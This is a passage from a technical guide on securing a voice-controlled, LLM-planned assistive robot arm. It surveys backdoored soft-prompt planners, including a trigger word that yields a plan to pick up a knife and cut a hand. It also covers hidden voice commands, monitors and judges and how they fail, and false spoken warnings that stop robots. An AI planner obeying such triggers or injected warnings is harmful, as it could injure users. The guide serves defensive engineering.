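minimise error(plan for a normal request, correct plan) + error(plan for a request with a trigger, harmful plan)

The first term makes the planner useful and the second adds the backdoor. A builder can't find the backdoor by reading the soft prompt, because the prompt contains only numbers.

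Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models, from the old GPT2-Large to Llama-3.1-8B and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. With two triggers per model, attack success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. These rates include partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and a plan with only the first two would score 67%, but the reported averages are too high for this to change the result much.

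Without a trigger, the backdoored planners almost never produced a harmful step. In a household simulator, their average success at six ordinary tasks was 44.5% to 70.7%, depending on the model, compared with 37.4% to 68.8% for planners without the backdoor. A test of ordinary tasks would therefore not reveal the attack. Results for single tasks varied so much in both directions that a small loss of quality would have been hard to detect anyway.

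Trying random words is not a promising way to find the backdoor either. When the researchers used their search method to choose ten triggers for GPT2-Large, other words set off the harmful plan in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 71.6% for ten triggers chosen by hand or at random.

The team also ran the planner on a real robot, a six-joint UR5e arm on a wheeled base with an overhead depth camera. When they added the invented word "herical" to a request to serve an apple, the planner produced a plan to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. They gave no count of trials, but the demonstration shows that an arm much like the example could carry out such a plan.

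### Whether speech would carry the trigger

Popular Science describes the robot as hearing a request that ended in the trigger "CF", but the experiments in *MuTRAP* added triggers to written requests. The paper reports no test with a speech recogniser. On a voice-controlled arm, the attack can work only if the recogniser transcribes the trigger correctly.

A speech recogniser such as Whisper might well get "herical" wrong. It favours common words, so it could write "heretical" or "hysterical", which consist of different tokens. The low rate of accidental activation suggests that a wrong spelling would usually not work as the trigger, although the researchers did not test words that sound like it. "CF" is more likely to be transcribed correctly because people often say pairs of letters, but it could come out as "C.F." or "see if".

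This protection is weak, because an attacker who knows that the planner will receive transcribed speech can look for triggers that recognisers spell correctly. An uncommon but real word, such as "marzipan", would probably work better than an invented one. It would also need to be rare in the user's speech, or the user could activate the backdoor by accident and expose it. If the messages are unprotected, an attacker on the network can avoid recognition errors by adding the trigger to the transcript. An audio-native planner has no transcription step that could alter the trigger, but nobody has shown that this attack works with sound.

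The example arm's fixed list of functions gives better protection. The list has no cutting function, so the planner can't request the plan from the demonstration. A backdoor could still make the planner choose another permitted destination. Requiring the object and destination to appear in the transcript would catch many of those calls, and a separate check of the whole plan, such as the same group's PROTEA, could catch others.

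The builder can also avoid the risk that *MuTRAP* describes by not using a soft prompt from someone else. A planner that only chooses among a few functions can probably manage with written instructions, which the builder can read. A digital signature on a downloaded model confirms that the file is the one the supplier released, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that the supplier added or missed.

Signatures are worth checking on updates too. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes how an outsider could alter a Unitree firmware update that the robot would accept, because the keys protecting the update were available to attackers.

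### Legal duties in the European Union

Companies that sell robot arms in the EU already have some security duties. Since August 2025, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required products that connect to the internet by radio, including Wi-Fi, to protect networks and personal data. The Machinery Directive, which covers the physical safety of robot arms, requires control systems to withstand faults and outside influences, but it has no specific rule on deliberate tampering.

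The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and adds cybersecurity requirements. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine will have to keep evidence of changes to its software. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. On the example arm, an unprotected topic that accepts joint angles from any laptop would probably not meet these requirements.

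The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected products more generally. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty doesn't cover flaws that only researchers have demonstrated. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include secure default settings and security updates throughout a product's support period.

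These are the dates in the laws as adopted, so a manufacturer should check for later amendments. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. An arm sold to assist a disabled person may count as a medical device. The act doesn't cover a student who builds an arm at home and doesn't sell it, but it may cover the company that sold the student a kit with a network connection.

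## Checking each plan before the arm moves

A plan check tests the function call itself, because signatures can't show whether the planner was misled. The check runs as a separate program from the planner, and the controller receives no path until the call has passed.

### Six checks on one command

For "Put the red cup on the tray", the planner returns `place(object="red cup", destination="tray")`. The table shows six checks applied to this call and to two tampered versions. In the third column, the planner receives the camera picture, and a card in view causes it to return "shelf" instead of "tray". In the last column, a hidden voice has changed the command, so both the transcript and the call contain "shelf".

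| Check | Correct call: tray | Only the call says "shelf" | Transcript and call both say "shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: a permitted function with an object and a destination | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Arguments: both are on the builder's lists, and the camera shows one match for each | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Authorisation: the builder allows this placement, and the transcript names both | Passes | Fails, because the user never mentioned a shelf | Passes |
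| Scene: the gripper is empty, the destination has room, and no hand is in the way | Passes | Not reached | Passes |
| Motion: the path stays within the limits and touches nothing | Passes | Not reached | Passes |
| Confirmation: the user approves the movement | User approves | Not reached | User can refuse |

The program compares names early because this takes almost no time, and checks the motion later because that check needs a finished path. It asks for the user's approval last, so that nobody has to judge a movement the arm couldn't make. But the user may take ten seconds to answer, long enough for somebody to move the cup or reach across the table, so the program should repeat the scene and motion checks after approval.

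The shelf is a permitted destination within reach, so the scene and motion checks would have passed both tampered calls. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of attack, in which the robot follows every safety rule while doing a task nobody authorised. It adds a separate gate for authorisation. The gate rejected every unauthorised action in live experiments with language models, but these experiments were preliminary and did not yet include a robot or a simulator.

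The program doesn't have to refuse every plan that fails a check. If the destination is missing or two red cups are in view, it can prompt the user to clarify. If the camera has no depth readings for the tray, the program can't check whether there is room, so it should wait.

### VoiceGuard's five rules

Xiao and Cossovich's VoiceGuard, the wheelchair-mounted arm with an audio-native planner, applies the first five checks in nearly this order. After the wake phrase, the planner (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) turns the recording into a function call, which the software stores in a packet with fields such as the target, the destination and a transcript.

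A set of fixed rules then checks that:

1. the function and its fields match the permitted format;
2. the target and destination are present and unambiguous;
3. the arm has a trained model for the task, and the task is authorised;
4. the controller is ready, the target is visible, and nobody has interrupted the arm;
5. step size, speed and reach are within their limits.

A packet that passes goes to a vision-language-action model trained for that one target and destination. If the user says "Bring that," the system asks the user to clarify, because the target is ambiguous. If a packet fails for any other reason, the request ends and the arm doesn't move. A separate detector on the laptop listens for "stop" and "pause" and sends them straight to the controller, without using a network connection or a language model.

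In the main test, the first author spoke 60 commands: ten phrasings of each of four supported requests, and 20 remarks that were ambiguous or not meant for the arm. The system responded correctly to 55. Xiao and Cossovich don't describe the five errors. Their type matters more than their number, because an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, but a packet built from a remark to a caregiver could start a movement.

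The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, which no check on the packet could have prevented. The arm halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement. These were small tests with lab members and a fixed tray. A study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review.

Nobody attacked the system. The five rules would reject an unknown function or an excessive speed, but if a visitor said the wake phrase and asked for the cup, the request would probably pass all of them, because none checks who is speaking. The design also has no step where the user approves the plan.

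Comparing the call with the transcript would add little when the same audio-native planner produces both. A builder who wants this check should run a separate speech recogniser on the recording and stop the arm when its transcript disagrees with the call.

The planner also fills in a field listing the checks the packet must pass. On the example arm, the plan check should keep its own list, because a misled planner could omit a check.

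### Testing a motion against a model of the scene

The scene and motion checks are only as reliable as the robot's model of the table. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built around such a model for an arm that pours. The system's planner can name objects and set a few values within fixed limits, such as how long to pour, but it can't specify positions or paths. A program rejects the planner's calls if they have missing fields, values outside their limits or objects that aren't in the scene.

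A depth camera locates the objects, and the software represents them as simple cylinders in MoveIt. It then runs through the whole movement in this model, from the approach to the retreat. The arm moves only if every part of the movement is within reach and free of collisions.

The researchers compared the system with a scripted version, which followed a fixed sequence written by hand, and an unstructured version, in which the language model set the order of steps. The comparison covered four pouring tasks, with ten trials of each.

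| Task | Full system | Scripted | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

The full system outperformed the unstructured version by 25 percentage points. The only difference was that the full system followed a fixed order of pick, move, pour and place, so the experiment shows that a fixed order helps. Both versions had the same scene check, so the experiment does not measure how much the check contributes.

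Retrying mattered more than the order. Without retries, average success fell to 25.0% because many failures were temporary. For example, an arm might be unable to reach a grasp from one angle but able to reach it from another. The example arm can safely try another grasp or path for the same function call, since the object and destination stay the same.

In another task, the arm put fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the remaining trial, it collided with something as it approached, because the model contained an error in the estimated position, near the edge of the camera's view, that made the path appear clear. All these figures measure reliability, and Hong and colleagues did not try to mislead the system.

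Their handling of unclear requests is worth copying. If the user asks for coffee in "the cup" and two cups are in view, the language model can inspect the scene and ask which cup the user means, but it can't call any function that moves the arm. If the user doesn't say which one, the task ends.

### Judging a step by the steps before it

Some plans are harmful only as a whole. Suppose a plan has the arm put the user's pills into a cardboard box and, several movements later, put the box into the bin. Both calls could pass the automatic checks, and a user who has forgotten the pills might approve the second.

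*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge for such cases. The program first removes from the scene description any objects that the plan doesn't involve. For each action, the judge then receives the current state of the remaining objects and a list of earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it isn't, the program makes a second request to a language model to update the state, for example by recording that the pills are now in the box. A ten-step plan therefore takes up to 20 requests, which could be slow.

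To test the judge, the researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours into household plans from a simulator. One was pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless actions separated the harmful ones.

The study compared step-by-step judging with a simpler method in which the model reads the whole plan once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught. The false share, calculated here from the published precision, is the share of the judge's alarms that were raised by harmless plans.

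| Judge | Recall, whole plan | False share, whole plan | Recall, step by step | False share, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With these three models, judging step by step caught hardly any more attacks and raised many more false alarms. Harmless actions, such as switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels, looked suspicious when judged one at a time. Three other models did worse when judging whole plans, catching 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of the harmful ones, but they caught substantially more when judging step by step. Altaweel and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on which model does the judging. All six models are now old, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison with a current one.

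False alarms would also be a larger problem in a home than in this test, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the judge raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches.

For a small set of objects, an ordinary program can keep track of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software agents that records which data each file came from, so it can stop an agent from emailing a harmless-looking report built from figures the user wanted to keep private. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record. It made no extra requests to a language model and took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. The example arm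 could keep a similar record of which objects are inside others, with a rule that nothing containing medicine goes into the bin.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) instead checks whether a plan makes sense. It uses a language model to find missing, misplaced and repeated steps, as in a plan for tea that pours twice and never adds any tea. It compares each action with no more than about five steps on either side, so it could miss the link between harmful steps that are farther apart. It could also miss a plan that puts the cup on the wrong shelf, because the steps can still be logical. Because it corrects the plan as well as checking it, the example arm would have to treat the corrected plan as a new command.

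### When the judge fails with the planner

If the judge and the planner use the same language model, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. In *PlanFlip* (2026), a study of software agents, judges built on the planner's model detected at most 12% of attacks on two of the models tested. A different model is a better choice for the judge, although models from different developers can still make the same mistake.

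Using different models for the planner and the judge doesn't help if both receive the same false information. PROTEA assumes that the scene description is correct and that the judge is trustworthy. If a sticker makes the system mistake a blue cup for the red one, the judge receives the description "red cup" and detects no problem. If a hidden voice changes the transcript, the judge compares the plan with the attacker's request and detects no mismatch.

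Adding more stages doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same early stage. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) examined SafePlan, an earlier defence that runs several checks in sequence. All of them compare the robot's actions with a specification written at the start, and none checks whether that specification is safe. An attacker who corrupts the specification therefore gets past every later check. In tests of RoboGuard, another defence, every harmful plan that got through resulted from an error in the safety rules, which a language model had written.

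The judge is also another model for an attacker to target. If it reads the text on a card, an attacker can write instructions there for the judge as well as the planner. On the example arm, the judge should receive only function names, object names from a fixed list, and states such as "inside the box". An attacker can still falsify these but can't use them to give the judge written instructions. The judge should also be able to stop a plan, but never to approve one that a fixed rule has rejected.

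### What the user should see before approving

Only the user can tell for certain that a hidden voice has changed the command, so confirmation is the last chance to catch it.

*A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters, 2026) describes a robot arm that needs an operator's approval on a web page before it makes any movement. The page shows the planned action and marks the target on the camera picture. In one example with overlapping dice, the vision model confidently marked the wrong one, and a person looking at the picture could have rejected it. With the best pair of models, the arm completed all 45 trials. The researchers don't report how often an operator rejected a target, so the trials don't show how reliably people notice a wrong one.

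If the vision program picks the wrong cup, a confirmation prompt based only on the user's sentence or the function call would not reveal the mistake, because both still contain "red cup". The prompt has to present the object and place that the arm will actually use.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer then approved or refused 12 actions by a software agent, six of which were unsafe.

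| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped more than showing the full log, since the estimated difference ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. When the harm depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

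The actions were emails, documents and purchases, so the percentages don't apply to an arm. But the example arm could use a similar design and display: "You asked for the tray. The arm will put the red cup on the shelf." Coordinates would mean little to most users. A picture with the cup and the shelf outlined would be clearer.

If the arm also shines a light on the chosen object and place, the light should point at the coordinates the arm will use. Then, if a forged message has changed the tray's coordinates, the light will miss the tray, even though an outline drawn from the original picture still surrounds it. After approval, the program should store the coordinates with the function call and require new approval if either changes.

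### How often people approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

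Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so a person with a robot arm moving near their face has a stronger reason to pay attention. Still, a user who gives 20 commands at each meal would receive more than 50 approval requests by the end of the day.

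Users of the coding tool rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual commands. People may therefore pay more attention when the program asks them to approve a complete task, such as laying the table, than when it asks about every cup. The program would then have to ask again if the plan changed.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of the 290 reports it examined to user review, including 80 in which actions ran under automatic approval. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant preferred doing the work alone to checking every step. Someone who can't lift a cup can't do the work alone, and may approve everything instead.

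The example arm should ask for confirmation before any movement that could hurt someone or that the user can't easily undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The arm would need approval to bring anything towards the face, handle a hot drink or put something in the bin, but not to move a cool cup to the tray. It would also need approval to put the cup on a shelf that the user can't reach, so the user could refuse the destination chosen by the hidden voice. The arm should use a fixed list to determine which movements need approval, because a misled planner could describe any of them as routine.

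## Letting people stop the arm by voice

An approved movement can still go wrong if the cup slips or a child reaches across the table just after the last check. Anyone who notices has to be able to halt the arm, including a visitor whose voice the system has never recorded. But a prankster can say "stop" too. A builder can't remove this conflict and can only choose how the word reaches the controller, how readily the system accepts it, and how long a false stop lasts.

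### False warnings given to a language model

The simplest design sends everything the microphone picks up to the planner and relies on the planner to stop the arm when somebody shouts a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested how easily false warnings disrupt this design.

In one experiment, four language models played the role of a household robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a home, a task such as fetching a bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attacker added a few words to the transcript, either an order to stop or a report of a hazard. The 15 warnings used ordinary language, so the attacker needed no knowledge of the model.

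The experiment tested only decisions, so no robot moved, and the warnings were given as text rather than played through a loudspeaker. Steinberg and Gal expect any speech recogniser to transcribe such common words correctly, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

The experiment compared three ways of routing speech. In the first, the operator's instructions and the warning shared an unlabelled transcript. In the second, labels marked the operator as verified and the other speaker as unknown. In the third, the operator's instructions arrived as text through a separate channel. The table gives the attack success rate, here meaning the share of trials in which the model chose to stop.

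| Model | Shared transcript | Transcript with speaker labels | Separate text channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

These are averages over all 15 warnings and seven different system prompts, so the most effective warnings did far better. Labels clearly helped only InternVL. The separate channel had the lowest rate with every model, but Steinberg and Gal place the false warning in the audio transcript in one passage and in the operator's text message in another. The result would support separating the channels only if the warning was in the audio transcript.

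A further test used the six most effective warnings, alone or in combination:

| Warnings | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two different ones | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

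Different warnings worked better than repeated ones on every model, although the difference was tiny for two warnings on Gemini. Steinberg and Gal describe variety as two to eight times as effective as repetition, but the ratio in these results ranges from 1.03 to 2.7.

They suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, as a person might after hearing a shout and smelling smoke. The models' explanations for stopping fit this idea. When the two warnings differed, 63% of the explanations mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46% when they were the same. But both warnings may come from one loudspeaker, which a transcript doesn't show.

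The picture helped the models reject some false reports. A false report of a spill on the floor stopped them in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a fault inside the motor, which a camera can't show.

### What the defensive prompts changed

One of the seven prompts described an ordinary household robot and contained no defence. The other six included instructions for how the model should treat warnings in the transcript. The next table shows the results for the five most effective warnings, averaged across the four models. "Any interruption" includes hard stops, needless alerts to a person, and replies in which the model acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task.

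| Instruction in the prompt | Hard stops | Any interruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered user's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and alert someone instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

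The instruction about the user's voice helped least, because a model can't recognise a voice from text. It even raised Qwen's rate of hard stops from 84% to 94%.

Other prompts replaced hard stops with smaller interruptions. When the prompt told Qwen to distrust all audio, it stopped in 10% of trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%. Qwen also interrupted its work when there was no attack, so Steinberg and Gal subtract that baseline and attribute 31.5 percentage points to the warnings. An acknowledgement uses up only one decision, so it does much less damage than a hard stop unless the attacker keeps repeating the warning.

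A prompt to distrust all audio reduced Gemini's interruptions from 77% to 5%, and a prompt to wait for three warnings reduced GPT-5-Nano's from 70.4% to 5.4%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the prompts change the form of the disruption without removing it, but that is too strong for these two models.

Prompting the models to distrust audio also weakens their response to real emergencies. With that prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. Waiting for three warnings is dangerous because it delays the stop. Saying "stop" three times with short pauses takes about two seconds, and a gripper moving at 0.25 metres a second travels half a metre in that time.

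Better wording is unlikely to solve this. If a false warning and a real one produce the same transcript, and the picture doesn't show which is real, the model can't respond correctly to both. A model with weaker safety training wouldn't help either. A version of Qwen with that training removed stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original.

The problem also persisted in four-turn conversations. With the prompt telling the models to distrust audio, hard stops fell to 1.7% or less on three models and to 16.5% on InternVL, but the models still interrupted their work in 31% to 79% of the turns with a warning.

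### Giving "stop" its own path

Steinberg and Gal argue that the problem should be fixed in the system's architecture, and recommend measures such as hardware interlocks and safety detectors outside the language model. They did not test any of these measures.

The example arm can have a stop path like the one in Xiao and Cossovich's VoiceGuard, in which a small detector listens for fixed words and signals the controller directly. Stopping then doesn't depend on the planner, which could overlook the word or reply to it while the arm keeps moving. A false report of smoke doesn't halt the arm, because the detector responds only to those words. The path also avoids cloud transcription services. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised service the attacker's most scalable route, since it could disrupt a whole fleet of robots at once.

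But a direct path makes a false "stop" more effective. In the study, the word alone stopped the models in only 10.4% of trials, averaged over all prompts and routes, while a good detector would halt the arm almost every time, whoever says the word. The direct path therefore solves the problem of missed stops, but the builder still has to deal with false ones in other ways.

Anyone should be able to stop the arm by voice, but only an authorised person should be able to restart it. Requiring speaker verification for the stop command could lead the system to reject a visitor who sees the arm pressing on the user's hand, or the user's own voice during a scream.

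A system that takes spoken reports of hazards also needs sensors. With a temperature sensor on the motor, the controller can stop the arm without anyone speaking, and the system can check a spoken claim that the motor is overheating. The models in the study did not receive temperature readings.

### What false and missed stops cost

A detector scores each sound and halts the arm if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches a mumbled "stop" but also reacts to similar words. Suppose a sensitive setting misses 2% of genuine stops and causes six false stops a day, while a strict setting misses 10% and causes one. If somebody needs to stop the arm once a day, then:

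daily cost = miss rate × cost of a missed stop + false stops × cost of a false stop

The costs below are invented points, chosen to show how the setting depends on the workplace.

| Situation | Missed stop | False stop | Daily cost, sensitive | Daily cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm on a wheelchair | 1,000 | 1 | 26 | 101 |
| Warehouse arm behind a fence | 10 | 30 | 180 | 31 |
| Warehouse arm with people in reach | 1,000 | 30 | 200 | 130 |
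| The same arm with a quick restart | 1,000 | 2 | 32 | 102 |

Wheelchair users and warehouses should choose different settings. A wheelchair user may be unable to move away from the arm, so a missed stop can cause an injury, while a false stop usually just delays a drink. In a warehouse where a fence keeps people away from the arm, a missed stop damages a parcel, but a false one may hold up the whole line. With these error rates, the sensitive setting is better if a missed stop is more than 62.5 times as bad as a false one.

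The third row is worrying because people work within reach of the arm, yet the setting that misses more stops costs less overall, since each false stop is expensive. A manager could easily be tempted to turn the sensitivity down. Shortening the restart is safer, and in the last row it makes the more sensitive setting cheaper.

False stops can be harmful for a wheelchair user too, for example when the arm halts with a cup tipped at the mouth and the user can't clear the stop alone. At 50 points per false stop, the strict setting would total 150 points a day and the sensitive one 320. Here too, the builder should make false stops less harmful instead of accepting more missed stops.

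A strict setting gives little protection against sabotage, because a clear recording of "stop" passes either threshold. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that someone close enough to play a warning could also unplug the robot. But a hidden loudspeaker can keep working after that person has left. If it causes 100 stops in a day, the arm loses more than 16 hours if each stop takes ten minutes to clear, or about 33 minutes if each takes 20 seconds.

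The fenced warehouse can leave out the spoken stop if it has buttons within reach and a gate that halts the arm when opened. Leaving it out would be much riskier for a wheelchair user who can't press an ordinary button.

### How far the arm moves before it stops

The arm keeps moving while a person notices the danger, says the word and waits for the system to respond:

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to say the word + time to halt)

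The table uses Xiao and Cossovich's median of 210 milliseconds, counted from the end of the word, for the last part of the delay. The other times are assumptions.

| Part of the delay | Time | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | 0.50 s | 12.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Saying "stop" | 0.40 s | 10.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Detecting the word and halting | 0.21 s | 5.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
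| Total | 1.11 s | 27.8 cm | 5.6 cm |

The calculation assumes the arm moves at full speed until it stops, so it slightly overstates the braking distance. But 210 milliseconds is a median, so about half of the stops took longer. A heavier arm may also need more time to brake.

Saying the word adds about twice as much distance as the machine's own delay, so a faster computer can remove only a small part of the total. A detector could react to the first half of "stop", but it would then also react to "stock" and "story". Slowing down near people is more effective. To keep the travel below 2 centimetres from the moment the user starts to speak, the speed limit has to be:

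0.02 m / 0.61 s = 0.033 m/s, or about 3 cm a second

### Why the arm also needs a button and contact detection

Someone who is choking or has a cup at their lips can't say "stop" clearly. A frightened person may scream instead of saying it. An attacker can also drown out the word with noise just before the arm does something harmful. A wired button works in all these cases if somebody can reach it. For the example user, it could be a switch beside the head, with a second button for the caregiver.

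VoiceGuard's 20 successful stops out of 20 are too few to show that a spoken stop is reliable enough. A detector that misses 14% of stops would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

With contact detection, the controller monitors joint torque or motor current and stops the arm when an unexpected rise shows that it has touched something, so nobody has to notice the problem or speak. However, it responds only after contact and can't detect that a smooth movement is heading towards the wrong cup. Xiao and Cossovich use this point to argue for a spoken stop, which lets the user reject a movement that breaks no physical limit.

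### What the standards require

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop device as one that a person operates manually. ANSI lists palm buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as possible forms, but not speech.

The ISO standard requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function. It must not interfere with other protection, such as a way to release a trapped person, or create new hazards. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before using it. The stop must last until someone resets it manually, and the reset must not start the machine. The emergency stop must not replace other safeguards.

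IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, quotes further clauses of the standard. The stop device must be red and within direct reach of the operator and anyone else who may need it. It must also be designed to prevent accidental use, preferably through its location. A microphone that responds to any voice in the room fits this rule badly. The stop also needs at least performance level c, on a scale from a to e that grades how reliably a control system performs a safety function. A word detector running on an ordinary laptop would be hard to certify at that level.

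The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires emergency, protective and normal stops. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the protective stop, which devices such as sensors trigger, has a default level of d, stricter than the c for an emergency stop. The standard also limits "reduced speed" to 0.25 metres a second, the faster speed in the table above.

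The normal stop is a new function that halts the robot safely without letting go of its load, for example at the end of a shift. It is partly intended to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A spoken "stop" on the example arm should work similarly, and the arm should also have a separate emergency button.

ISO 10218 can apply to the warehouse arm, because ISO counts warehouses as industrial environments, but it doesn't apply to an assistive arm. ISO 13850 is the better guide for an arm on a wheelchair, because it excludes only hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

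Using a phone as the microphone in a warehouse may bring extra safety requirements. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, a German occupational safety body's account of the draft, explains that any portable device that can start the robot needs an emergency stop. It also needs an enabling switch that halts the robot when the person lets go of the switch or squeezes it fully. According to IDEC, at least one emergency stop must also always be available on the machine itself, so people still have one if the phone's battery is flat.

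### Restarting after a false stop

The arm should treat the emergency button and the spoken stop differently. After someone presses the button, a person has to find out why, release the button and give a new command. IDEC quotes a similar rule, which requires instructions to tell people to inspect the machine before releasing the device.

When someone says "stop", the arm should brake, keep any cup it is holding level and save its unfinished plan. Cutting power to the motors could make a light arm sag and spill the drink. The screen should show that the detector picked up the word "stop", because an inaudible command could have triggered the detector and the user may not know why the arm stopped.

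One press of the user's switch clears the stop without moving the arm. The program then repeats the scene and motion checks and shines a light on the next target. A second press starts the movement at a low speed. The whole process could take about ten seconds. As with approvals, a spoken "continue" should not be enough to restart the arm.

The switch also needs an option that makes the arm slowly retrace its last few centimetres, in case it has stopped against the user's hand or face. A user who can't operate any switch needs the system to call a caregiver automatically, because a false stop could otherwise leave the user stuck behind a motionless arm.

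The arm should obey every "stop", even after several false ones. If the detector instead ignored the word for a few minutes after repeated false stops, an attacker could cause them on purpose and then trigger a movement that the user could not stop by voice. The arm should also record the time of each "stop" and the direction it came from, so that somebody can find the television or hidden loudspeaker responsible.

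## Testing the whole pipeline

The example arm can put the red cup in the wrong place even when every stage passes its own test. The assessor should therefore test each stage alone, then test the stages together, and then attack the arm. The tests without attacks show how often the arm makes the same mistakes on its own, which the assessor needs to know to interpret a count of successful attacks.

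### From single stages to a connected arm

In the first round, the assessor measures the best that each stage can do by giving it a correct input and comparing its output with the right answer. The speech recogniser receives clear recordings, the planner receives typed sentences, the vision program receives the names of objects that are on the table, and the arm receives positions measured by hand.

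In the second round, each stage receives whatever the stage before it produced. *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype for Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (Tran Viet, Nguyen Canh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two six-joint arms and a depth camera in its head. The arms alone missed their targets by about 1.3 centimetres on average. When the vision program supplied the targets, the average error rose to 1.83 centimetres, and in two of ten trials it exceeded 3 centimetres. Both averages are larger than the 1 centimetre of clearance that the gripper in the earlier calibration example had on each side of the cup.

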